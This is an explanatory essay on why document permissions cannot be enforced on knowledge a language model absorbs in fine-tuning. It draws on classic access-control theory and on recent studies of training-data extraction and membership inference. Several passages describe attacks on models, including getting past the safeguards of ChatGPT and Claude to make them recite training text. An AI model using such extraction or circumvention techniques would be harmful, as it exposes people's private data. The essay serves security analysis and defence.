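# Why access controls cannot be enforced on knowledge stored in model weights

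## What does access control require, and how can a model be given an organisation's documents?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may read, change or run what. Nearly every organisation that keeps files on shared computers uses it. For example, a payroll clerk can open the salary records and an engineer cannot, although both log in to the same system. Organisations now also use language models, programs that answer questions and draft text, to work with those files, and one way to do this is to train a model on them. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes every answer, and everyone who queries the model draws on the same weights. Permissions are set on files, and whether an organisation can also enforce them on what a model has learned from those files depends first on what access control requires.

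### Lists, roles and clearances

The most common way to control access to a document is an access control list (ACL), which names the users and groups who may read it. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish two steps that must happen before anyone can read anything. The system must authenticate a person, by verifying that she is who she claims to be, and someone must authorise her, by granting her access to particular information. They add that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion, so that a person who isn't on the list gets no access. If someone is left off by mistake, the organisation then finds out through a complaint to the help desk, which is much better than discovering a mistake through a leak.

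An entry on the list can be a single user or a whole group, such as a mailing list. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft on AI in companies, describes this as the usual arrangement in file systems such as SharePoint and Google Workspace. Roles work in a similar way, with the permission attached to the job. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health clinic in which doctors, nurses, technicians, office staff and patients may each see a different part of the clinic's data. It defines a security domain as a set of documents that all require the same credentials to read. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier compared such a set to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them.

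Governments and armed forces also give each document a classification (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and each person a clearance on the same scale. Need-to-know categories, often called compartments, restrict access further at every level and usually correspond to projects. An officer with a Top Secret clearance who is not involved in a submarine project may not read even its Confidential papers.

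Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, turned this practice into mathematics. For a reader S (strictly, a program running on the reader's behalf) and a document O, access is secure only if

clearance(S) ≥ classification(O), and categories(S) ⊇ categories(O).

The second condition means that the reader's categories include every category on the document. Security engineers know the rule as "no read up". Bell and LaPadula call any access that breaches either condition a compromise. They prove that a system never reaches a compromise if it starts without one, it grants new access only where both conditions hold, and nobody changes the clearances or labels. The proof is a short induction, since each step adds only permitted accesses to a collection that was already permitted.

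The theorem is about access to labelled objects, so it protects information only while the information stays under the right label. Bell and LaPadula recognised that somebody with permission to add text to a Confidential file might add Secret material, which colleagues with only a Confidential clearance could then read. The system therefore has to control what goes into a file as well as who opens it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early attempt at this, a system named ADEPT, which tracked the classification of all the data used to make a new file and gave the file the highest of those classifications. They considered such mechanisms rare and incomplete.

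### The check at the door

A rule needs some component to apply it. The classic account of that component is in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which a panel of specialists prepared for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. Its existing remedy was to clear every user to the level of the most secret material on the machine. This removed the danger from insiders "by definition", in the panel's words, but it was expensive. The panel thought a proper solution might save 20 to 40 per cent of the cost of running systems with classified data, by cutting spending on surplus clearances, duplicate computers and the physical protection of terminals.

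Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every request for data against the permissions before releasing the data. Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works. These requirements are hard to meet. Anderson gave the example of a Honeywell machine of the day, which fell short even though its hardware resembled a reference monitor in confining each user's program to its own area of memory. Programs called on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and the hardware suspended the confinement while most of the operating system ran. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test exhaustively, and several teams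 had already broken into it.

The second requirement, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, is that the system must check every access to every object. They treat it as the main foundation of a protection system. They picture a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who needs a reliable way of knowing who is asking and a current list of who is allowed in. They are therefore suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If an engineer leaves a project on Monday, a result remembered from the week before will still let her in on Tuesday. They also advise designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users share, since any such mechanism, especially one with shared variables, could carry information from one user to another.

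A check of this kind is deterministic. The same user, document and list always produce the same result, which is the one the permissions require. Bell and LaPadula wanted this from the start, writing that a model of a secure system must offer "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy". The distinction has become relevant again with language models, which usually generate text partly at random and may give different answers to the same prompt. Microsoft (2025) applies it to defences against prompt injection (attacks that plant instructions in text that a model will read). It defines a probabilistic defence as one that makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, and a deterministic defence as one that guarantees that a particular attack fails, even when parts of the system behave unpredictably.

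A probabilistic defence does not amount to access control, even if it rarely fails. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reference monitor that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time. Someone who wants the data will target the remaining 1%. If attempts are independent, a hundred of them give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers do better because they search for wordings that work instead of choosing attempts at random. The same objection applies to training a model never to reveal something, which Christodorescu and colleagues say provides a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs the model receives. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that probabilistic solutions are "not satisfactory" for access control.

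That verdict is right about what access control promises, with two qualifications. First, deterministic enforcement can still fail, because an administrator can put the wrong name on a list and ordinary software has bugs, as Anderson's Honeywell example shows. But an engineer can in principle find the faulty line, correct it, and know that the same request will fail from then on, whereas a model that wrongly allows a request once in a hundred times has no such line to correct. Second, probabilistic defences are still useful. Microsoft keeps them as extra layers where nothing better exists, as with injected instructions, which nobody yet knows how to detect deterministically. It relies on permissions and outright blocking to limit the damage when those layers fail.

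### Two ways to give a model private documents

A language model supplied by its developer was trained on a very large body of text, but not on a particular company's pay file. The knowledge it can state without being given a document is called parametric knowledge, because the model's weights are also known as parameters. A company that wants answers about its own affairs can either add to that knowledge by training the model further on its documents, or include the documents in the model's input when someone asks a question.

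Fine-tuning adds to a model's knowledge by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of documents. The training program runs a passage through the model, compares the predicted words with the actual ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more probable. It repeats this over the whole set, perhaps several times. Jayaraman and colleagues formally describe fine-tuning as changing the values of a subset of the model's parameters. In some methods, this subset is an adapter, a small separate set of weights attached to a base model that stays fixed. If the company later deleted the documents, the model would still use what it had learned from them.

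Companies have good reasons to fine-tune models on their own documents. Bhatt and colleagues mention programming assistants that have learned from a firm's code and drafting tools that follow its templates. They cite work that found fine-tuning better than retrieval at embedding specialist knowledge in a model, and they note that a model which already knows the material needs shorter prompts, which cost less to process. Their paper describes part of a fine-tuning service that Microsoft sells to large firms, so its case for fine-tuning may be biased. Still, shorter prompts do save money, and a model can learn house style more easily from a thousand examples than from three.

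Retrieval does not change the weights, and the documents stay in a store. When a user asks a question, the system searches the store and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt. The model then uses them to answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Because the documents are still separate and keep their access lists, a permission filter can remove passages the user may not read before the model receives them. Many companies combine the two methods, and Bhatt and colleagues see retrieval mainly as a complement to fine-tuning.

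A user may not be able to tell from an answer alone whether it came from retrieval or fine-tuning, but the difference is large for access control. Retrieval involves a new request for particular documents on behalf of a particular person for each answer, whereas in fine-tuning the training program processed the documents once, perhaps months ago, and not on behalf of any particular person.

### Four documents and four employees

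Suppose, for example, that a small company has four employees and four documents: a staff handbook, an engineering plan, a pay file and a memo about a possible merger. Ana runs the company, Ben and Chloe are engineers, and Dev handles the payroll. Anderson recommended setting out permissions as a matrix, which here has a row for each person and a column for each document.

| | Handbook | Engineering plan | Pay file | Merger memo |
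|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | may read | may read | may read | may read |
| Ben | may read | may read | no | no |
| Chloe | may read | may read | no | no |
| Dev | may read | no | may read | no |

Each column is one document's ACL. No two columns are alike, so the four documents form four security domains. The employees can't be ranked by a single level of access, because Ben can read the plan but not the pay file, while Dev can read the pay file but not the plan. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, the company needs categories as well as levels. Suppose it marks the memo Secret and everything else Internal, and puts the plan in an "engineering" category and the pay file in a "pay" category. Ana gets the only Secret clearance and both categories, Ben and Chloe get "engineering", and Dev gets "pay". The two conditions then reproduce the table.

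As long as the documents are files, a reference monitor can easily enforce all this. When Ben asks for the pay file, the monitor checks the list and denies the request.

The company then fine-tunes a model on all four documents. The monitor still enforces the files' access lists, but the model is a new object and nobody has written a list for it. The company could label it as ADEPT labelled its output, by the most restrictive of its sources. If the categories carry over too, the model is Secret with both "engineering" and "pay", and only Ana may use it. Bhatt and colleagues' rule gives the same result, since it lets a person use a fine-tuned model only if she may read every document that went into it. The rule is safe, but it limits the model to the one employee who could already open all four files. Dev cannot even ask it how many days of leave the handbook gives him. If the company opens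 the model to everybody instead, Ben can put questions about salaries to a model trained on the pay file. The company presumably wants all four employees to use the one model, and each to get from it only what she or he may already read.

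## Why do document permissions disappear when a model is trained?

The company loses its permissions at one identifiable step, when the training program turns the text of the documents into changes to the weights. The program works from a measure of error called the loss, written ℓ(d; θ), where d is a document and θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights. The loss is high when a model with those weights gives a low probability to the words that actually occur in d. For each weight, the program works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates, one per weight, is the gradient, ∇ℓ(d; θ). The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

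θ′ = θ − η Σᵢ ∇ℓ(dᵢ; θ)

Here dᵢ is the i-th document, Σ adds up the gradients of all documents, η is the learning rate (eta, which sets the step size), and θ′ is the new set of weights.

No ACL appears in this formula. The company can use its ACLs to choose which documents go into the sum, but an included document's text changes the weights in the same way no matter who is allowed to read it. Training programs used in practice refine the formula, for instance by averaging recent gradients, but these refinements also use only gradients. Adding the ACL to the top of each document wouldn't restore the check, because the ACL would just be more text for the model to predict.

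### One weight and two documents

A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show what the sum does. Suppose w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the company trains on the handbook, with a gradient of −2, and the pay file, with a gradient of −3. Then

w = 0 − 0.1 × (−2 − 3) = 0.5.

The handbook contributed 0.2 to w and the pay file contributed 0.3, but nobody could tell that from 0.5 alone, because gradients of −4 and −1 would have given the same weight. The model uses 0.5 for every user. If it answers by multiplying a number in the prompt by w, Ben and Dev both get 5 when they enter 10.

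Recording each document's contribution during training and subtracting the pay file's 0.3 whenever Ben asks would work only if training stopped after one step. The program computes the second step's gradients at a weight that both documents have already moved. Suppose the handbook's loss is ½(w − 2)² and the pay file's is ½(w − 3)², which gives the gradients above at w = 0. At w = 0.5 the gradients are −1.5 and −2.5, so the second step takes w to 0.9. The pay file's recorded contribution is now 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and subtracting it leaves 0.35. But training on the handbook alone would have reached 0.38. The pay file has also changed the handbook's recorded contribution, and a real model takes a great many such steps.

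Each document's gradient generally changes most of the weights during training, so having billions of weights doesn't by itself keep the documents separate. Jayaraman and colleagues say that a security domain "affects" the weights that its data changes, and note that existing fine-tuning methods train on all the domains together with no built-in segregation. In the four-document example, the handbook, plan, pay file and memo would all affect the same weights.

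### What a reference monitor would have to check

According to Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), a reference monitor can check access only if the system's memory consists of separate objects, each with a fixed name and a value that can change. An access matrix lists which objects each user may observe and which she may alter. The monitor works correctly if what a user sees depends only on objects she may observe, she changes only objects she may alter, and the new values she writes depend only on objects she may observe.

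The company's file server fits this description. It holds four named objects, and Ben's row in the matrix lets him observe two. After training, the pay file is still there under its own name, but what the model learned from it has no separate name. It is stored in the weights, which are a single additional object, so the monitor can only let Ben use all of them or none. Labelling each weight separately would not help, because every weight that all four documents changed would need the same label.

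Rushby's mathematics also leads to Bhatt and colleagues' rule that only people cleared for every training document may use the model. Rushby proves that a system with such a monitor is secure if two further conditions hold. First, if one party can write to an object that another can observe, the policy must allow information to flow from the first party to the second. Second, if the policy allows that flow, the second party must be able to observe everything the first can. Suppose the training program is the first party and Ben is the second. The program writes the weights and Ben observes them through the model's answers, so he would need permission to read everything the program read, including the pay file, which he isn't allowed to read. Rushby shows that his conditions are sufficient for security but doesn't claim they are necessary, so breaking them doesn't prove that anything reaches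 Ben, which depends on what he sees in the model's answers.

### Noninterference

Rushby complains that rules about access describe a mechanism, and so offer no guidance where the mechanism proves inadequate. A fine-tuned model is a case of this, since the rules are about objects and the relevant object has gone. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, had proposed a requirement about what users see. One group of users is noninterfering with another if what the first group does, using certain commands, has no effect on what the second group can see. To test this, take the whole history h of commands given to the system, delete the ones that must not affect Ben (Rushby calls this purging), and compare:

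output to Ben after h = output to Ben after purge(h)

If this holds for every possible history, Ben can't learn anything about the deleted commands, including whether anyone gave them. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that other people can create, change or delete without interfering with a certain user. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system must always report to her that it doesn't exist, whatever the others have done since.

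Ordinary fine-tuning fails the test because purging Dev's command changes Ben's output. In the one-weight model, Dev stores the pay file, the company trains for one step, and Ben enters 10 and gets 5. If Dev's command is purged, the company trains only on the handbook, which leaves w at 0.2, and Ben gets 2. A language model's answers vary, so one would compare the probabilities of the possible answers instead, but a change in the weights normally changes those too.

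This standard is strict, and a model can fail it without doing serious harm. The pay file might only make the model's prose a little stiffer, in which case Ben would see a difference but learn no salary. The argument establishes that the pay file can affect what Ben sees, but experiments are needed to measure how much he could learn from it. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model could reveal a good deal without repeating a line of the original, for example by paraphrasing a confidential compensation policy.

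Organisations sometimes want a narrow path of this kind. Rushby describes a "downgrader", a trusted component that is the only route by which information is allowed to pass from Top Secret to Confidential. The training program is in that position in the fine-tuned model, but nobody designed it to decide what to release.

Noninterference also shows why an inspector can't find a breach by reading the answers. Suppose the model tells Ben that a senior engineer at the company earns about 70,000 a year. The answer would be the same whether the figure came from the pay file or was a fair guess from job advertisements in the model's original training data. Only a comparison with the model the company would have had without the pay file could settle which it was. The tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* states more generally that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing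 certain behaviours". Bhatt and colleagues raise the same objection to commercial filters that scan a model's output for sensitive material, because a filter cannot determine whether an answer derives from training data that the user isn't allowed to read.

### Facts that no document states

The knowledge discussed so far came from documents with ACLs, but a model can also infer things that no document contains. In the main experiment of *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024), the researchers gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement named any of the five cities. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly (Paris, for City 50337) 56% of the time on average.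 It seems to have worked this out during training, because a model that had not trained on the statements essentially failed when given up to 200 of them in its prompt and not allowed to reason step by step.

The ability was unreliable. Treutlein and colleagues built the data specifically to test for it, and they thought models of the time were unlikely to show it where it mattered for safety, since that would require far more complex inferences. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now old.

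It is hard to say whose permission an inferred fact requires. Suppose the handbook states that all staff shares vest if the company changes hands, and the engineering plan schedules the conversion of the customer database to a competitor's format. Someone who reads both may well guess at the merger. Ben is allowed to read both documents and breaks no rule if he works it out himself, but the company has reserved that fact for Ana. Goguen and Meseguer write that their approach doesn't address the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information, which they call the aggregation problem. So even a model that satisfied noninterference perfectly could reveal the merger to Ben.

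The model might instead infer from the plan and the pay file together that the company is about to close a team. Ben may read only the plan and Dev only the pay file, so telling either of them would violate noninterference. The safe course is to require permission for both documents, which only Ana has. But applying that rule requires knowing which documents the fact came from. In the city experiment, thousands of statements each contributed a little to the answer, and no single one revealed it.

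### When permissions change

Permissions also change after training, and the weights stay as they are. Goguen and Meseguer's model of a secure system shows what the company has lost. It has two parts, a state, which includes the files and messages, and a separate table of what each user is permitted to do. What a user sees is a function of three things:

out(state, table, user)

In a system with access controls, some commands change only the permissions table, and every later output can depend on the new version. A fine-tuned model's answer depends only on its weights and the prompt, so changing the table has no effect on the answer.

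Suppose Ben moves from engineering to sales, and an administrator removes him from the engineering plan's ACL. The file server refuses his next request for the plan, but the model still answers his questions about it. Even a perfect method for removing the plan's influence from the weights wouldn't solve this, because Chloe is still an engineer and entitled to the plan. The company can block Ben from using the model, as the rule of Bhatt and colleagues would require, but he then loses its help with the handbook too.

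Revoking Ben's access to the plan is supposed to stop him from reading more of it, even though no access control can make him forget what he has probably already read. With the model, he can still ask next month about a chapter he never opened. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about systems that remember the result of an earlier check applies especially strongly here. The training program read the plan when everyone using the model had the right to see it, and each later answer relies on that one reading.

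### Labels that the model learns

Since the weights don't show where knowledge came from, the company might train the model to name its source. A monitor could then check that source's ACL before releasing the answer. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to name its sources, though they proposed this to help readers verify answers, not as access control. They generated 100,000 short documents from facts about invented people, gave each document an identifier, and continued training TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, on the documents with the identifiers inserted. They then used half the documents to teach the model to answer a question and cite its source, and tested it on the other half.

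In the version that repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. Its first choice of source was right in 47.3% of those cases, so it gave both the right answer and the right source about 42% of the time. When random eight-digit identifiers replaced the ones built from people's surnames, its answer accuracy rose to 95.9%, but its citation accuracy fell to 39.8%.

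When the identifier appeared only once in a document, the model could hardly cite the test documents unless Khalifa and colleagues also trained it to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Training programs often pack several documents into one sequence to save computing time. In early trials, this led the model to tie a document's identifier to facts from neighbouring documents, so the researchers had to block it from using text in one document while processing another.

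These figures probably understate how well the method could work for permissions. The company only needs to know which of four security domains an answer came from, which is easier than picking one document out of 100,000, and larger models may learn the labels better. But even a very accurate label would still be a prediction, generated from the same weights as the answer, whereas an ACL entry stays as an administrator set it. If the model wrongly attributes a salary to the handbook, the monitor will check the handbook's ACL, find Ben on it, and release the salary, even though the monitor is working correctly. The experiment also assumed that each fact appears in exactly one document, so it leaves open what label a fact like the identity of City 50337 should get.

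### Could a model respect permissions in principle?

None of this proves that a model can't respect permissions. The system around the model could supply a credential that shows who is asking, as a third input besides the weights and the prompt. A function of all three could, in principle, give each user exactly the answers she is entitled to. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a function. The model responds as usual if the user's permissions cover everything that her question, the accompanying text and any tools require, and otherwise it refuses.

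The example with one weight made the argument look stronger than it is, because a model can keep two documents' contributions separate by storing them in different weights. Suppose the company trains a weight a on the handbook alone and a weight b on the pay file, and the model uses a + c·b, where the system sets c to 1 for people who may read the pay file and to 0 for everyone else. With the same gradients as before, one step gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. The model computes Dev's answers with 0.5 and Ben's with 0.2, the value it would use if the pay file had never existed, so it passes the noninterference test. The argument from the update rule therefore applies to undivided weights, which every document has changed and every answer uses, but not to a design that divides its weights by permission.

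Jayaraman and colleagues define enforcement in terms of such a division. They consider access control correct if the model answers each user with only the weights affected by domains that user may read, plus any weights that belong to no domain. This definition is useful only if the domains affect different weights. In the company's undivided model, all four domains affect the same weights, so the model would satisfy the definition even if it gave Ben his colleagues' salaries.

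An undivided model might still learn to take account of the credential. Li and colleagues fine-tune models to do this and report a "near-zero" success rate for unauthorised requests. But even a model that computed their ideal function perfectly would fall short of noninterference. When Ben asks a permitted question about the handbook, the answer still comes from weights that were changed by training on the pay file. A refusal can also reveal that there is something to hide, whereas Goguen and Meseguer would require the system to behave as if the file didn't exist. A company might not mind this for the pay file, since Ben presumably knows that it exists, but it would mind more if the model refused to discuss a merger.

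The more serious difficulty is that even if training happened to produce undivided weights that respect every permission, the company would have no good way of finding out. For conventional systems, Rushby's version of the unwinding theorem lets engineers verify noninterference one operation at a time. They must show that states which look alike to a user give her the same outputs, that such states still look alike to her after the same operation is applied to each, and that an operation by someone who must not influence her leaves her view unchanged. If every operation meets these conditions, noninterference holds for every sequence of operations, however long.

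For the model with two weights, the crucial part of this check takes one line, because setting c to 0 removes b whatever its value. If the model has learned its own rule for using the credential, engineers can't examine that rule as a separate component, because it is stored in the same weights as the salaries and English grammar. They can only test the model with prompts, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Anderson's panel considered a few hundred thousand instructions too many to test exhaustively, and even TinyLlama has 1.1 billion weights.

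## How much restricted material can users get out of a trained model?

Ben isn't allowed to read the pay file, but he can use a model that his company trained on it. He might get the model to repeat part of the file word for word, or to state a salary in different words. If he has heard rumours of a merger memo, he might find out whether the model was trained on one. He might also learn something restricted by accident, for instance when the model helps him draft an email. Researchers have measured word-for-word copying much more than the other kinds of leakage, probably because a program can easily check whether two pieces of text match.

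### Text from the original training data

Extraction means obtaining training text, or its content, by querying a model. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) traces the early work. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text and picked out passages it had probably memorised. In 2022, they found that larger models memorise more, and that extraction works better when a passage occurs often in the training data or the prompt contains more of the text that came before it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from various models and found a way around the training that normally kept ChatGPT from reciting it.

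More recent commercial models can recite text too. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, but only after the researchers circumvented its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% without this step, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The companies have since replaced these models.

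A famous novel is a poor test case for restricted material such as a pay file, because the web is full of copies and quotations of it. In the single-author preprint *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) used 500 more ordinary documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text, each containing an email address or telephone number. For each document, Maricato gave Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, the text just before the address or number and generated 32 continuations. For 83 of the documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number and did not produce it after an unrelated passage.

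Longer passages were much harder to recover. In Maricato's test of ordinary prose, a smaller Pythia model reproduced hardly any more of the next stretch of text from documents it had trained on than from documents it had never seen. Only computer code showed a large difference. One would expect this, since a model must get every token (a word or piece of a word) right to recite a passage. If it gets each token right 95% of the time, it has about a 77% chance of getting five in a row right (0.95⁵), but only about a 0.6% chance of getting a hundred right (0.95¹⁰⁰). Real probabilities vary from token to token, but a salary is easier to recover than a long passage because it is only a few tokens long.

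### Fine-tuning on private documents

A company's fine-tuning set is much smaller than the Pile, and training usually goes through it several times, so each document has more influence on the weights. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron. They used 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 that contained a phone number, each of which they included one to five times. They gave each model the text before each number and checked whether it continued with the right digits. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran a similar test on four small models, with up to fifty copies of each email address or phone number. In one experiment, they trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 contact details each time and changed only the number of copies.

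| Copies in the training set | Llama-3.2-1B (Al Sahili and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5-1.5B (Al Sahili and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B (Noor and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 44.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 94.4% | 36% |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | 90% |
| 50 | not tested | not tested | 98% |

Both studies found that repetition greatly increases extraction, but their results differ for details that occur only once, which matter most for a pay file. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have memorised some of the numbers before fine-tuning. People also put their phone numbers in their signatures, so a number in a single test email may have occurred in other emails too. Noor and colleagues used a training set about four times as large and a low learning rate, both of which reduce memorisation. Results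 also varied widely among their other models. For Gemma-3-1B, extraction was almost zero at ten copies but 61.7% at fifty.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used documents that had never been public, including 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. They trained models to write follow-up plans, so people's names appeared in the input but not in the output the models were trained to produce. Given the text before a name and its first letter, Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but each total included only 15 different names. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. A model can evidently complete some names without having been trained on the records, so an extraction count means little unless researchers run the same test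 on a model that never had them.

The experiment closest to Ben's situation, in *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), used federated fine-tuning, where several organisations train one shared model without showing each other their documents. One legitimate user of the shared model queried it for personal data that only another legitimate user had supplied. The attacker recovered 22.9% of 8,870 items from one model and 28.95% from another. This required prompting with 71,006 different openings, and some common items may have turned up by chance.

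### Facts in new words

Ben doesn't need the pay file's exact words to learn what Chloe earns. The best evidence for this comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who trained a model to cite its sources and were not studying attacks. The model answered most questions about invented people correctly without any text from its training documents in the prompt. The researchers had trained it to answer such questions, but a company that wants a useful assistant would do the same.

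Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tested the recall of facts more directly. They gave each of a set of real clinical cases an invented patient identifier and trained models to name the diagnosis from the case description. They then tested the models with only the identifier, so a model could do better on patients from its training set than on new ones only by remembering which diagnosis belonged to which patient. The models did retain such links, and they retained more of them the longer they were trained. An employee who knows a colleague's name could similarly ask a model about that colleague's pay without having an excerpt from the pay file.

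Both experiments tested for short facts, which are easy to mark right or wrong. It is harder to judge whether a model has revealed the substance of a strategy paper. Bhatt and colleagues base their warning about paraphrased disclosure on a hypothetical example, not a measurement.

### Was a document in the training set?

Sometimes a document's existence is itself secret. If Ben could confirm that the company's model had trained on a memo about buying a certain competitor, he would learn that the company had considered the purchase without reading the memo. Membership inference means testing whether a model trained on a given text. It usually relies on the tendency of models to assign slightly higher probabilities to text from their training data. Researchers often report its success as the AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside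 the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For large pretraining sets, the result is often close to 0.5. In a benchmark by Duan and colleagues, cited by Al Sahili and colleagues, both groups of documents came from the Pile, and existing methods often did little better than guessing. Some higher scores are misleading. On another popular benchmark, Maricato reached 0.97 with a program that never queried the model. The program could separate the two groups by their wording because they described events from different periods.

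Membership tests work better on fine-tuned models. Noor and colleagues' test scored above 0.96 on several models in one part of their study, but only between 0.51 and 0.74 under the three-pass training of their main experiment. The same method was close to chance (0.54) at predicting which of the training contacts the researchers could extract. A company therefore can't use a membership test to find out which of its secrets users could extract from the model.

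Ben would also need the memo's text or something close to it, and many methods require the model's exact probabilities, which a chat window doesn't normally show.

### What raises and lowers leakage

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues offer an explanation for most of these results. A model first learns what its training examples have in common and, with more training, what is specific to each. Developers usually watch the model's loss on documents held back from training and stop when it no longer falls. In these experiments, memorisation kept rising after that point, until training had lasted about ten times as long. Memorisation also increased with higher learning rates and with smaller training sets, in which each example accounts for a larger share of the updates.

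Models also memorise what they can't work out. In one test, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave invented job applicants a "portal number" calculated from other details in their files. When the rule for calculating it was simple, the models learned the rule and memorised hardly any individual numbers, but they memorised the numbers when the rule was too hard to learn. By the same logic, a model could work out a salary that follows from a published pay scale, but it would have to memorise a one-off bonus.

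This makes rare secrets among ordinary documents especially vulnerable. The researchers mixed 20 examples, each containing a random "favourite number", into a training set of 2,000. The other examples kept the overall loss falling, so training continued, and each pass gave the model another chance to memorise the 20 numbers. By the usual stopping point it had memorised them almost perfectly, although the overall loss showed no sign of a problem. The pay file and the merger memo would be in much the same position among thousands of routine company documents.

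Repetition does not always determine what users can extract. In the hospital records, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the models memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times as high. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) had already linked memorisation to how much of the input a task requires the model to retain.

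The evidence on model size is also mixed. In pretraining, larger models usually memorise more. The share of contact details that Maricato recovered rose from 5.6% with a model of 410 million weights to 16.6% with one of 6.9 billion. In fine-tuning, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size if training stopped at the usual point. None of the fine-tuning experiments described so far used a model with more than 12 billion weights, so their results may not hold for the much larger models that companies can now fine-tune.

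Later training can make older material easier to extract. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails and had then trained on other text, which made the pairs harder to retrieve. Fine-tuning the models again, on examples they had generated themselves, raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points. It had no effect on a comparison model that had never seen the pairs, so the gain depended on earlier training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuned models recited between 2.5 and more than 15 times as much of the test books as ordinary GPT-4o did, even when the fine-tuning set contained only Haruki Murakami's books and the test books were by other authors. Ben can't fine-tune the model from a chat window, but his company may update it every few months, and the results of a leakage test may no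 longer hold after an update.

Many remedies follow from the causes of memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recommend stopping training when the loss on held-back documents stops falling, using the lowest learning rate that works, and training on as much data as possible. These measures all reduced memorisation in their experiments, but none eliminated it. Removing duplicate documents should also help, although Maricato found no measurable benefit for contact details in one pair of models.

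A more drastic measure is Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that the model never learns a passage as an unbroken sequence. *Apertus* (2025), a family of open models, was trained with this method on data that included passages from old books repeated up to 128 times, and tests found no verbatim memorisation of them. That is impressive for copyright, but less reassuring for a pay file, where leaking one short fact is enough to be a breach. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested about a dozen standard remedies, including Goldfish loss, and almost all of them barely reduced the memorisation of sensitive details. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, prevented extraction in tests by Noor and colleagues but made the models less accurate.

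### Leakage in everyday work

Bhatt and colleagues write that a fine-tuned model can also disclose restricted material during routine work, when nobody is trying to extract it. This is plausible, because an employee preparing for an annual review might ask "What does a senior engineer earn here?", and so might someone with malicious intent. But most of the extraction experiments give the attacker the exact text that precedes a secret in the training data. Few employees would type that text by chance, so the experiments' success rates can't be used to estimate how often accidental disclosure happens.

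Plain queries can recover much less. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a public set of instructions and answers, then gave it 10,000 queries. No response exactly matched a training answer. Once the model chose a different word, the rest of the response usually differed too. However, long answers are hard to match exactly, and a response that didn't match could still contain the one figure that mattered.

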